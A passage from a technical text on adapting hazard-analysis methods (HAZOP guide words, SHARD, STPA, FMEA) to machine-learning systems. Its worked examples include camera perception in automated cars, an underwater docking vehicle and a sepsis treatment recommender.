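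Other engineers prefer to analyse the control loop around the model. Leveson's general argument for STPA applies here because a learned model can contribute to an accident without any component failing. One group of researchers tried STPA on a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and a generative model, and found that its main steps still worked with a few adaptations. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 gives a worked example of STPA.

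An STPA analyst can start by asking when it would be dangerous for the car to keep its speed, which does not require a specification for every image. It would be dangerous, for example, if a person were in the road and the driving software had no record of them. The analyst might then require the car to slow down wherever the detector is known to be weak, a solution that a study of the detector alone could easily miss. Someone still has to find the conditions in which the detector fails. STPA leads analysts to look for those conditions, and more specific guide words may help to identify them.

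## Guide words for perception, training data and networks

Safety engineers have adapted guide words to three parts of a learned system: the scene in front of the sensor, the output that the model passes on, and the training that produced the model. Each adaptation adds guide words or gives existing ones new meanings. SHARD's five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) already cover every wrong output in principle, but a new word is useful if it helps analysts think of a deviation they would otherwise miss. For example, an analyst who had only the word "value" might not think of a person in dark clothing or a label that keeps changing.

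### Light, scene and camera

The number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels has almost 740,000 digits. Nobody can test a vision program on all of them, so testers need a way to choose. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues used HAZOP to list the conditions that make images hard to interpret.

Zendel and colleagues studied the path of light instead of a pipe. Light from a source passes through a medium, such as air or fog, reflects off one or more objects and reaches an observer, which is the camera's lens and electronics. An algorithm then processes the digital image. Information about the scene can be lost or distorted at every stage, and they call any condition that causes this a visual hazard. Strictly speaking, these conditions are causes rather than hazards, because glare, for example, becomes dangerous only if the program then misses something important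 and a machine acts on the result.

They divided the path into seven locations, separating single objects from groups of objects and the lens from the electronics. Each location has its own parameters. For example, the medium's parameters are its transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. Of the 17 guide words, seven come from ordinary HAZOP, five are about space and five are about time.

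With 52 parameters, this gave 884 combinations. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts spent a year on the work. Several people interpreted each combination separately before comparing their answers. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several. The final list contained 947 entries, and the table shows five of them.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Possible result |
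|---|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object: texture | No | The surface looks uniform | The program cannot match points between two images |
| Objects: reflectance | Close | A shiny object is nearer the camera than expected | The program treats a mirrored scene as real |
| Objects: positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program confuses one object with another |
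| Lens: aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens project the aperture's outline | The program treats the outline as an object |

### Finding gaps in test data

Testers mainly use the list to check whether a set of test images is varied enough. They discard the entries that do not apply to their program, then look for at least one image showing each of the others. If an entry has no image, someone still has to create the test it describes.

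Zendel and colleagues tried this on stereo vision, in which a program finds the same point in the images from two cameras and uses the shift in its position to calculate its distance. They judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not assess the other 106 from the images alone. They then searched three public test sets.

| Test set | Image pairs | Entries with an example | Share of the 289 relevant entries |
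|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The newer Middlebury set has about an eighth as many image pairs as KITTI but covers three quarters as many entries, so the size of a test set is a poor guide to its variety. All three sets lack many of the effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

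To test whether the entries matter, Zendel and colleagues marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo programs. For every program and every test set, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. Experts with the list can therefore pick out difficult areas, but nobody did the same task without it, so the study does not show that they would otherwise have overlooked those areas.

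The KITTI results were the most erratic because the true distances in that set came from a laser scanner. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces are hard for both lasers and cameras to measure. True distances were available for 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% in the marked areas, so a tester using such data has less to check against where the program is most likely to be wrong.

The general list was also ambiguous, because different analysts interpreted the same entry differently. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, therefore rewrote it for stereo vision as 117 precise descriptions. For example, the guide word "no" applied to an object's reflectance became a well-lit scene containing a very dark object without texture or shading. An analyst studying a pedestrian detector could easily adapt this description to a person in dark clothing.

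They checked the new list against five families of test sets. They found usable examples of 48 entries and no example at all of 50. The missing conditions included a cracked lens, a cloud of pollen or leaves, one camera slightly out of focus, and dried mud on one lens, which a car could easily meet on any winter journey.

Zendel and colleagues classify some missing tests as border cases, in which the program should still give a meaningful result, and others as negative cases, in which they expect it to fail. Negative tests are still useful because they check that the program fails in a defined way, such as by marking part of the image as invalid. SHARD analysts similarly ask whether the design can detect a deviation.

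One of the stereo programs in the 2017 study was a learned network. For this network, as for the other programs, the images containing visual hazards were concentrated among the difficult ones. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, later used classifiers to pick out such images automatically from raw recordings. This could save a lot of searching, although a classifier can also miss an unusual image.

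Working only through the finished list has the usual limits of a checklist. A team with a different sensor, such as sonar, would do better to draw its own path from source to receiver and apply the guide words to it.

### Errors in the picture of the road

CV-HAZOP helps analysts find reasons perception might fail. Molloy and McDermid instead start from the failures that would reach the driving software. They divide an automated vehicle into four elements, which sense, understand, decide and act, and apply guide words to the information that passes from understanding to deciding.

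A hazardous internal system state arises at this point, meaning that the vehicle's picture of its surroundings is seriously wrong. Small errors do not count, because every picture is slightly out of date and has limited resolution. The error can also be about the vehicle's own condition, for example if the software records the brakes as working when they have failed.

They considered SHARD's guide words but thought that SHARD implicitly assumed simple flows, such as single numbers, whereas camera images are complex. So they went back to the eleven standard HAZOP guide words. They dropped "before" and "after" because the order in which software identifies objects does not affect the finished picture of the road, and added "intermittent" because of known malfunctions in perception systems.

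| Guide word | Meaning for a perception system | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant part of the scene | Similar to omission; a detector misses people partly hidden by trees |
| More | Reports several things that are not there or not relevant | Reflections from glass buildings add objects; a detector of taxiway lines picks up joints in the concrete |
| Less | Misses several relevant things | Useful when the system miscounts objects of one kind |
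| As well as | Reports something that is not there | A car's display shows a cloud as a crossing lorry |
| Part of | Misses something that is there | Very similar to "less"; one pedestrian hides another |
| Other than | Classifies something wrongly | A car classifies the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gives a number the wrong sign | A pedestrian seems to approach the car while walking away |
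| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safe driving requires | The car may respond unnecessarily |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe driving | In the Uber crash in Tempe, the system identified the victim as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Intermittent | Reports an object in some images but not others, or keeps changing its classification | The system in the Uber crash repeatedly reclassified the victim |

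Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that five of these words overlap ("no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of") and that experience might reduce them to false positives and false negatives. They also stress that a deviation is not always dangerous. The imaginary lorry would vanish as the car moved on, but a car that slowed for the moon might be hit from behind because other drivers would not expect it to brake.

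The Uber crash is a strong reason to include "intermittent" as a guide word. As Elaine Herzberg crossed the road, the software changed its classification of her several times in the last few seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would continue along the left-turn lanes instead of across the car's path.

An analyst who considered each wrong label by itself would have recorded a value failure and perhaps judged it tolerable, because the software still had an object in roughly the right place. The danger arose because the software discarded the object's record of movement when the label changed. A design that kept the record could have coped with the same unstable labels. The guide word leads an analyst to the right question, but answering it requires knowing how the tracking software works.

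### A lane-keeping analysis

Molloy and McDermid demonstrate their method on functions that keep a car in its lane, control its distance from the car ahead and brake in an emergency. They first write a scenario for each function, describing the road type, the goal, the conditions for starting, and what counts as success or failure. The scenario for lane keeping covers motorways, other main roads and town streets. The analysis covers six pieces of information from the camera, and the table shows one deviation for three of them.

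| Information | Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | As well as | The area includes ground beside the road | The car drives onto the hard shoulder of a motorway, or onto a pavement in a town |
| Lane markings | Intermittent | The system recognises the markings only some of the time | The car drives erratically, which may lead to a collision |
| Curvature of the lane ahead | Less | The bend seems gentler than it is | The car does not slow down enough and crosses into other lanes or leaves the road |

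The effect of the last deviation can be calculated from the car's sideways acceleration on a bend, which is v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the radius of the bend. Molloy and McDermid use a UN regulation's limit of 3 metres per second squared in normal operation. On a bend with a radius of 250 metres, this allows a speed of about 27 metres per second, or 99 km/h. If the system estimates the radius as 400 metres, it will allow about 125 km/h, and the actual sideways acceleration will be 4.8 metres per second squared.

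The opposite error would make the car slow down more than necessary. Molloy and McDermid expect traffic to build up behind it, or another car to cut into the gap in front. They use "more" and "less" to separate a serious error from a mainly annoying one. An analyst who wrote a single row for "value" might have merged them.

The causes column is the weakest part of the tables. Nearly every row has the same few entries: a malfunctioning camera, incorrect interpretation of the camera data, a value out of range, conditions that hide the road, and a conflict with stored data. "Incorrect interpretation" only means that the model made a mistake. CV-HAZOP could supply more specific causes. For lane markings, its entries on reflectance and regular patterns might lead analysts to consider sunlight on a wet road or the striped shadow of a roadside fence.

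The record is also incomplete. Six pieces of information and ten guide words give 60 combinations, but the lane-keeping tables contain only 26, with no explanation for the other 34. "Late" never appears in them, although lateness was important in the Uber crash. A car at motorway speed covers about 15 metres in half a second, so the tables should at least include a late warning that a lane is ending.

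The tables also contain a mistake. The rows for emergency braking list braking too early as the effect of overestimating the distance to the car ahead, and braking too late as the effect of underestimating it, which is the wrong way round. The corresponding rows for cruise control correctly list getting too close as the effect of an overestimate. The guide words prompted the right question in both places, and a written record at least lets a reviewer notice that the answers are inconsistent.

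Molloy and McDermid leave safety requirements out of the tables but give examples in the text. If a forward-facing sensor reports an object behind itself, the software should reject the reading. To show why a requirement that may seem obvious is worth writing down, they cite a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values. Sensors should also monitor their own condition. For example, changes in the pattern of scattered light can indicate rain or fog, and the car could then slow down.

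They suggest that carmakers could share one analysis of each common function and extend it for unusual designs, much as aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards. The Airbus A380 has steerable landing gear, so its engineers had to add the possibility of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. Sharing would avoid a lot of repeated work, but engineers would learn little from a shared analysis about the mistakes of a particular learned model, since two models that do the same job can fail on different images.

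### The three levels of HILLS

Qi and colleagues extend guide words to training and to the network itself. Their method, HILLS, is a "hierarchical HAZOP-like" analysis with three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal structure. They illustrate it with an underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock. YOLO, a neural network, locates objects in the vehicle's camera images, and other software uses the result to work out the vehicle's position and plan a path.

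| Level | What analysts examine | Example of a deviation | Cause | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | The user, the hardware and data transmission | "No action": the vehicle follows an erratic path | The sensor briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, settings, deployment and localisation | "Wrong label": the model becomes less accurate | A person mislabels an image | Check the labels |
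| Inside the network | Feature extraction and object detection | "Wrong extracting": the network gives a wrong output | Someone chose unsuitable settings | Use explanation tools to find the fault |

Qi and colleagues call a problem at either of the lower levels a latent hazard, because it cannot lead to an accident until the hardware acts on it. They record attacks separately as threats.

For the development level, they redefine three guide words. "Part of" means an incomplete definition or setting, such as when someone cleans only some of the data and leaves other values out of range. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data. "More" has the same problem here as in earlier attempts to apply HAZOP to software, because analysts need to know what there is more of. Extra data usually helps, but a thousand extra pictures of the dock in clear water could make the model worse in murky water.

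Qi and colleagues also add five words:

- "Wrong" means a wrong setting or data value.
- "Invalid" means a data value or flow that is invalid and may conflict with other components.
- "Incomplete" means an incomplete data value.
- "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data.
- "Incapable" means that nobody can label part of the data.

A careless label may lead to a collision at the dock, so analysts need to connect the three levels. Qi and colleagues propose matching guide words across them. If "no action" appears at the system level and "no localisation" at the development level, analysts should consider whether the two are related. Words with similar or overlapping meanings, such as "no" and "part of", can also suggest a connection.

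They admit that experts may choose different words for the same problem, and that the matching works only in the ideal case of identical words. A more serious problem is that failures change form as they spread, as in Pumfrey's example, where missing data became an incorrect output. Mislabelled training images ("wrong") could make the network miss the dock ("no"), after which the vehicle might steer by an old position ("late"). No two steps in this chain share a guide word, so a search for matching words would not find it. Analysts would do better to trace each deviation from one step to the next, as in SHARD.

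Qi and colleagues also sketch how to assign probabilities to the connections using a Bayesian network. In this diagram, arrows join threats, causes and protections, and each item has a table showing how its probability depends on the items that lead to it. The probabilities in their example are only illustrative, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the vehicle would miss its dock. Qi and colleagues suggest setting the probability of some attacks to 100%. Real figures would have to come from experts who know the system, and the paper describes the practical use of such networks in HILLS as an open challenge.

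### Treating part of a network as a node

A neural network processes data in layers, each of which performs a fairly simple calculation on the previous layer's output. In HILLS, analysts treat each layer as a separate node (the equivalent of a pipe in a chemical plant) only if the network has five or fewer layers. They divide larger networks, including the one in the underwater vehicle, into blocks of many layers each.

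The design intent does not specify what numbers the feature-extraction block should output, so analysts cannot call an extraction wrong until the final output is wrong, and by then they have already found the deviation. Many of the suggested remedies are also general advice. For imprecise extraction, the published table recommends a network with more layers, which a developer might try after any disappointing result and which does not help identify the images that cause trouble.

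One of the more specific entries covers ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If training updates are too large, parts of the network can get stuck at zero for every image and stop learning. A developer can count the stuck parts and make the updates smaller. The entry is useful, but the mistake is in a training setting, and an analyst could have found it at the development level with the guide word "wrong setting".

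The best argument for looking inside the network comes from an entry on pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values and can lose information. If these layers shrink the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, a light on the distant dock that was 20 pixels wide becomes narrower than one cell of the reduced image, and the network may lose it or place it inaccurately. An engineer can respond by keeping a more detailed version of the image or by requiring the vehicle to come closer before it relies on the camera.

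An engineer can act on this entry because a person chose how much the network shrinks the image. Training produced the numbers inside the feature extractor, so an analyst who labels that block "wrong" has no design decision to question or change. Explanation tools may show which part of the network contributed most to an error, but the developer will usually still have to change the data and retrain the model.

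Qi and colleagues assume that protections are easier to add at the higher levels, and allow analysts to skip analysing the inside of the network if those protections are enough. Starting with the higher levels seems right. For the underwater vehicle, acoustic guidance would help with a failure of the camera or the network, whatever the cause.

### Hazard analysis of data sets

Aircraft software engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a detailed requirement, but nobody writes such requirements for the numbers in a learned model. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes to partly make up for this by analysing the data. The paper notes that most existing techniques compare the number of examples of each attribute with the number developers expected, without considering how dangerous a shortage would be.

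Suppose a model helps aircraft find the runway, and wet runways at night account for 1% of landings and 1% of the training images. A hazard analysis would justify collecting many more of these images if the model's errors in those conditions could send an aircraft off the runway, even though a simple count would show no shortage.

Carter and colleagues suggest a form of FMEA for this purpose. Analysts go through the attributes, sources and samples in the data, rather than components, and record how a fault in each would affect the model. They do this before anyone collects the data, using the hazard assessment of the whole system to decide which attributes matter most. If a gap remains, the developers can create artificial data or require another part of the system to compensate. They should tell the certification authority about any gap they cannot close.

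Unlike a guide-word study, this analysis has no prompts for finding attributes that nobody has listed. If the list does not mention wet runways, no row of the table will cover them. Carter and colleagues give only one worked example, an extract from CV-HAZOP, which had grown to 1,469 entries by then, so the entries had already been found using guide words. Their proposal is most useful for turning such a list into decisions about what data to collect. Analysts would still need to add the expected effect of each entry on their own model.

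### The ML FMEA

Torc's ML FMEA divides the process of building a model into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing how the finished model performs in use. Its prefilled template lists failure modes, causes and good practices for every step. For instance, if data collection takes too long, developers may train the model on images from the wrong season. Teams adapt the entries to their project and score each failure as in an ordinary FMEA.

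Like a HAZOP record, the template has a column for guide words, including "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". A HAZOP team uses guide words to fill an empty table, but here they mostly classify entries that somebody has already written. In the data preparation step, all three words appear with the same failure mode, "insufficient data preprocessing", but with different causes.

Some of the ready-made protections do not fit their causes well. For example, the template's protection against developers choosing poor features is to document changes to the data. Good records may help someone find the mistake later, but they will not improve the features. Torc suggests using the template as a checklist and says future work needs to demonstrate the method on a real example.

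Developers who want to find problems specific to their project could apply SHARD's original five words to the same steps. For the underwater vehicle, take the function "collect training images of the dock":

- Omission: the collection contains no images of the dock in murky water.
- Commission: some of the training images are also in the test set, which makes the test results look too good.
- Early: the team took the pictures before engineers replaced the camera.
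- Late: pictures of a new type of dock arrive after training has finished.
- Value: the pictures show a different dock from the one in the label.

The template includes some of these problems in general form, such as test data that is not independent of the training data. An analyst using the guide words identifies the murky water and the new camera because they are thinking about one particular vehicle.

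### What the new words add

The table compares the more distinctive additions with the prompts that SHARD analysts already have.

| New word | Nearest SHARD prompt | What analysts gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | Repeated or periodic omission; value | They look at a series of images and ask what happens when a label changes |
| Reverse | Value | They consider the wrong direction of a movement or a bend |
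| Spatial periodic | Value | They think of railings, tiles and other repeated patterns |
| Wrong, invalid | Value | Very little, except that "invalid" covers conflicts between components |
| Incomplete | Partial omission | Nothing |
| Perturbed | Value or commission | They consider an attacker as a possible cause |
| Incapable | None | They consider inputs that have no agreed right answer |

"Incapable" is the only one of these with no counterpart in SHARD. A service has a right value by definition, and SHARD's five guide words describe ways of failing to deliver it. But some underwater images are so murky that nobody can say whether they show the dock. This problem is common with learned models. SHARD analysts might notice it when they write down what a flow should contain, but none of the guide words would lead them to it.

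Qi and colleagues identify data that nobody can label but make little use of this finding. They recommend checking the labels and keeping the classifier's accuracy above a set level, but neither measure settles what the vehicle should do with such an image. It would be better to let the model report when it cannot classify an image. The vehicle could then use that report to decide when to apply one of their system-level protections, which is to keep a safe distance when uncertain.

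"Perturbed" describes a cause, so it belongs in a different column from the deviations. It is still worth including for systems that an attacker might reach, because ordinary tests measure how often a model fails on typical inputs, but an attacker can search for a rare input that makes it fail every time.

None of the publications that introduced these words compared analysts who used them with analysts who had only the shorter list. The evidence for them therefore consists of individual examples, of which the Uber crash is the most convincing. Using all of them on every flow would also take a lot of work. The six pieces of lane-keeping information would need 60 prompts with Molloy and McDermid's ten words, but only 30 with SHARD's five.

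Keeping the five words and adding the useful new ones as variants of "value" would take less work. Pumfrey found no variants that suited every application, but analysts of a camera system need only those that suit cameras: the wrong kind of object, the wrong number of objects, the wrong direction, a result that changes from image to image, and an image with no agreed answer.

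## A worked study: a model that recommends treatment

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein to keep up the patient's blood pressure. If fluids are not enough, they add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Over 40% of patients who reach this stage die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and experts still debate the right balance between the two treatments. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that recent trials have not settled whether patients should get more or less fluid early on.

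A model that recommends doses is hard to analyse for hazards because nobody can write down the right dose for every patient. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) applied SHARD to such a model. The analysis team was two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant. Jia's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), gives the full tables.

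### From the record to the patient

The York team adapted a model from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). In four-hour steps, the model receives 47 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and treatment so far. Its output is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The median doses for the vasopressor levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

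The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward. The model gained 15 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 15 if the patient died. Smaller rewards along the way depended on organ function and on the blood level of lactate, which rises when organs get too little oxygen. The 2017 developers chose this approach because the medical literature doesn't make clear which treatments are good, so they had no correct answers for a model to copy.

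A program learning a game can try out moves, but this one could not experiment on patients. It learned from American intensive care records in a public database called MIMIC-III, using about 21,000 cases. In the planned workflow, information passes through four steps:

1. Staff and laboratories enter the patient's measurements in the electronic record.
2. Software passes the 47 values to the model, which recommends doses.
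3. A doctor, who has already written down an initial choice, reads the recommendation and makes the final decision.
4. A nurse prepares and gives the drugs.

Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. The York team asked for the doctor's own choice before showing the model's recommendation, so that a later trial could measure how much the model changes doctors' decisions.

The team worked backwards from the nurse, as Pumfrey advises, and identified six hazards with vasopressors: giving none, giving one unnecessarily, giving the wrong drug, giving the wrong dose, changing the dose suddenly, and giving it late. A sudden change is easy to miss because SHARD analysts study one service at a time, and each of two consecutive doses may be reasonable by itself. The danger comes from the difference between them, much as it came from changing labels in the Uber crash. The guide word "value"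 does not refer to earlier doses, so someone had to know that doctors normally change doses gradually. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so any change in dose affects patients quickly.

The team did not use the guide word "early" because researchers are still investigating whether doctors should start vasopressors sooner. This is a good reason not to call an early start a hazard, but "early" can mean other things when applied to the recommendation itself.

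### The five guide words applied to the recommendation

The table rows marked "Jia" condense entries from the thesis, except for the detection entries, which are illustrative. The rows marked "Illustration" are invented, but their facts about the training data are real.

| Guide word and deviation | Cause | Possible effect | Detection | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: no recommendation appears | Missing test results; fault in the display software | No vasopressor; low blood pressure continues | Easy, because the screen is blank | Good software and interface design | Jia |
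| Commission: advice appears for a patient unlike those in the training data | Developers excluded children and patients whose treatment doctors may have withdrawn | Doctor gives unsuitable or unwanted treatment | Possible by checking the record against the exclusion rules | Give no recommendation and explain why | Illustration |
| Early: the next recommendation comes before the record reflects the last dose | Four-hour steps mix readings from before and after a dose change | Doctor raises the dose again; blood pressure goes too high | Possible by comparing the times of the dose and the reading | Require a new blood pressure reading first | Illustration |
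| Late: advice comes after the doctor needs it | Late test results; slow algorithm | Delayed treatment; higher risk of death | Possible with a timer | Analyse the software's timing | Jia |
| Value: the dose is wrong | Inputs describe the patient's condition poorly; someone enters a value in the wrong units | Harm from too much or too little of the drug | Difficult if the dose is plausible | Choose inputs that doctors consider important; test on unseen records | Jia |
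| Value: the dose changes suddenly | Training does not penalise large changes | After a drop, very low blood pressure or a heart attack; after a rise, high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat | Easy by comparison with the previous dose | Add the change in dose to the inputs; penalise large changes in training | Jia |
| Value: the dose is wrong for a rare kind of patient | The training data contain few similar patients | Harm limited to one group, which average results can hide | Possible only with enough records of such patients | Show the doctor how many similar patients the data contain | Illustration |

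Jia does not list "commission" separately because an unnecessary recommendation counts as a wrong value. This is logical, since one of the vasopressor levels is zero. But it makes analysts less likely to ask whether the system should be advising on this patient at all.

The output format rules out one deviation, recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic, because the model recommends only an amount equivalent to a dose of noradrenaline.

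"Omission" and "late" mostly lead to familiar software and staffing problems. The causes specific to a learned model appear under "value" and are much vaguer. Jia lists the same five for a wrong dose, a sudden drop and a sudden rise: insufficient inputs, a coarse reward, an unsuitable cost function (the formula that training is meant to minimise), poor settings and unsuitable training data. Like the causes given for the pedestrian detector, these could explain almost any mistake.

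Some of the resulting requirements are equally vague, such as the one for an "appropriate" reward function. Developers can count sudden changes in the recommended dose, so the most useful requirement is that these changes be "close to clinician practice". Jia also finds SHARD very difficult, if not impossible, to apply to the inside of a complex network, which is consistent with the trouble Qi and colleagues had treating parts of a network as nodes.

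### A new training objective

The team defined a sudden change as one of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive steps. They then found each patient's largest change in 2,160 test cases held out from training. The table combines the counts with Jia's estimates of average reward, where a higher number should mean better outcomes for patients.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change | Estimated reward |
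|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

The original model had the best estimated reward but by far the most sudden changes. A developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen it. The hazard analysis gave the team a reason to count the sudden changes as well.

They responded by adding the latest change in vasopressor dose to the model's inputs and a penalty to its cost function. The new function is:

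L = E[(Q_target − Q)²] + λ₁ max(|Q| − Q_limit, 0) + λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Q is the model's estimate of the future reward from giving a certain dose to a patient in a certain condition. The first term is the average squared error in these estimates, and the second discourages implausibly large ones. The third term is new and penalizes only the part of V_change above 0.75, where V_change is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous dose. The developers choose λ₁ and λ₂ to weight the two penalties.

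Using the median doses, a change from the lowest level to the highest is 0.786, which exceeds the 0.75 limit. A change from the second-lowest level to the highest is 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted, although it is almost as large. Jia reports that the modified model's changes are more reasonable overall, but gives exact counts only for the 0.75 limit. Counts at several limits would show whether some of the sudden changes had only become slightly smaller.

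Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, although the modified model still makes sudden changes for nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did. They had not set a number for "close to clinician practice" in advance. The modified model also keeps only about a quarter of the original model's estimated advantage over the doctors. Some of that advantage may not be real, because the researchers estimated it by simulating patients' responses with a model fitted to the same kind of records.

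The four-hour steps also make the results harder to interpret. A nurse could raise the dose gradually over four hours, so a large difference between two recommendations need not mean a sudden change for the patient. But a patient whose blood pressure collapses may need a large increase at once. If the penalty made the model take two steps to reach the highest level, its advice could be four hours late. Analysts should therefore apply the guide word "late" to the modified model.

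The team changed the model in response to this hazard only, and has not tried the model on patients. They also checked which inputs most influenced the modified model and found sensible ones, such as an organ failure score. But this check covered only whether the model recommended a vasopressor, not the dose, so it cannot explain the remaining sudden changes.

### The doctor as a safeguard

A bad recommendation can harm a patient only if the doctor accepts it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 intensive care doctors would reject unsafe advice in a simulated ward. The patient was a mannequin, and the researchers had invented the AI's advice. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion,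 they caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

The other 8% got through even though the researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme. Doctors would probably miss a larger share of subtler errors. The doctors in the study also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, which may have made them more careful than they would be after months of good advice.

Doctors can also improve on poor advice without recognising it as dangerous. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. The system's recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care doctors. Those who received a simple recommendation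 did better than the advice but still often missed the best treatment. They chose it in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

### Checking predicted deviations against records

Analysts can use hospital records to check how often a predicted deviation happens, as the York team did for sudden changes. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports the same check for four hazards in another sepsis model, the AI Clinician. Each hazard involved giving too little or too much of a treatment, such as the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure.

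They retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions at 984,269 points in the records. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. By this count, the original AI Clinician was slightly safer than the doctors, whereas the York team's original model was much worse than doctors on sudden changes. The researchers tested different models and counted different deviations, so neither result shows that a model is safe in general.

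One of the four definitions also looks too broad, so it may count reasonable decisions as deviations. It covers patients with low blood pressure who get no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Doctors made this "unsafe" choice in 54% of the cases where blood pressure was low. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the data probably included some patients near the end of life.

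Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, used records to check the causes in a SHARD analysis. People made all the treatment decisions, and machine learning only analysed the records. The study concerned beta-blockers, which reduce the risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke) after chest surgery. Patients who took them before surgery should continue afterwards, but this is difficult if surgeons have removed the food pipe, because the patient cannot swallow tablets and some common beta-blockers have no injectable form.

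The analysts drew a flowchart of the decisions that doctors, pharmacists and nurses make, and applied SHARD to it. They then searched MIMIC-III for evidence on one hazard, a patient not getting a beta-blocker.

| Predicted cause of a missed beta-blocker | Evidence from the records |
|---|---|
| Nurse withholds it because of low blood pressure | Supports the prediction: the chance of getting the drug is 24% with low blood pressure and 45% without |
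| An epidural (pain relief through a tube near the spine) causes the low blood pressure | Unclear |
| The drug is in a form that the patient cannot take | None |
| Nobody prescribes or dispenses it | None |
| The ward has too few staff | None |
| The pump or other equipment fails | None |

The evidence came partly from a Bayesian network, a probability diagram like the one Qi and colleagues sketched for the underwater vehicle. The team fitted the network to data from 7,202 hospital stays. For chest surgery patients who had taken beta-blockers before surgery, the estimated chance of atrial fibrillation was 60% if they did not receive the drug afterward and 49% if they did.

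This falls short of confirming that continuing the drug helps, although Jia and colleagues take it as confirmation. Nurses withhold beta-blockers from patients with low blood pressure, who may be sicker and more likely to develop an irregular heartbeat anyway. The diagnosis codes the team used also cover other heart rhythm disorders. The network correctly classified 72% of patients overall but identified only 6% of those who had atrial fibrillation.

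The analysts had expected epidurals to lower blood pressure, which would lead nurses to withhold beta-blockers. Instead, the network linked epidurals directly to missing beta-blockers and had no direct link between epidurals and low blood pressure. The team wondered whether nurses were withholding the drug whenever they knew a patient had an epidural.

The researchers used process mining, which reconstructs the order of events from the times in the records. Among 141 epidural cases, low blood pressure came directly after the epidural 88 times. None of these patients had both undergone chest surgery and taken beta-blockers beforehand, so most had no particular reason to get the drug. This explained the direct link without assuming that nurses had behaved unusually.

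The team concluded that epidurals were not causing the low blood pressure in this setting, and left them out of their safety argument. That conclusion goes too far, because low blood pressure often followed an epidural. None of the 141 patients belonged to the group for which the analysts had made their prediction, so the records could not confirm or refute it. Jia and colleagues recommend collecting more data on such patients, but they should have done this before changing the safety argument.

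The analysts had also guessed that understaffing might be the most likely cause of missed doses. MIMIC-III contains no staffing data, so the study could not test this. A cause that is not recorded in the data should stay in the hazard analysis until someone finds another way to check it.

### How gaps in training data become clinical hazards

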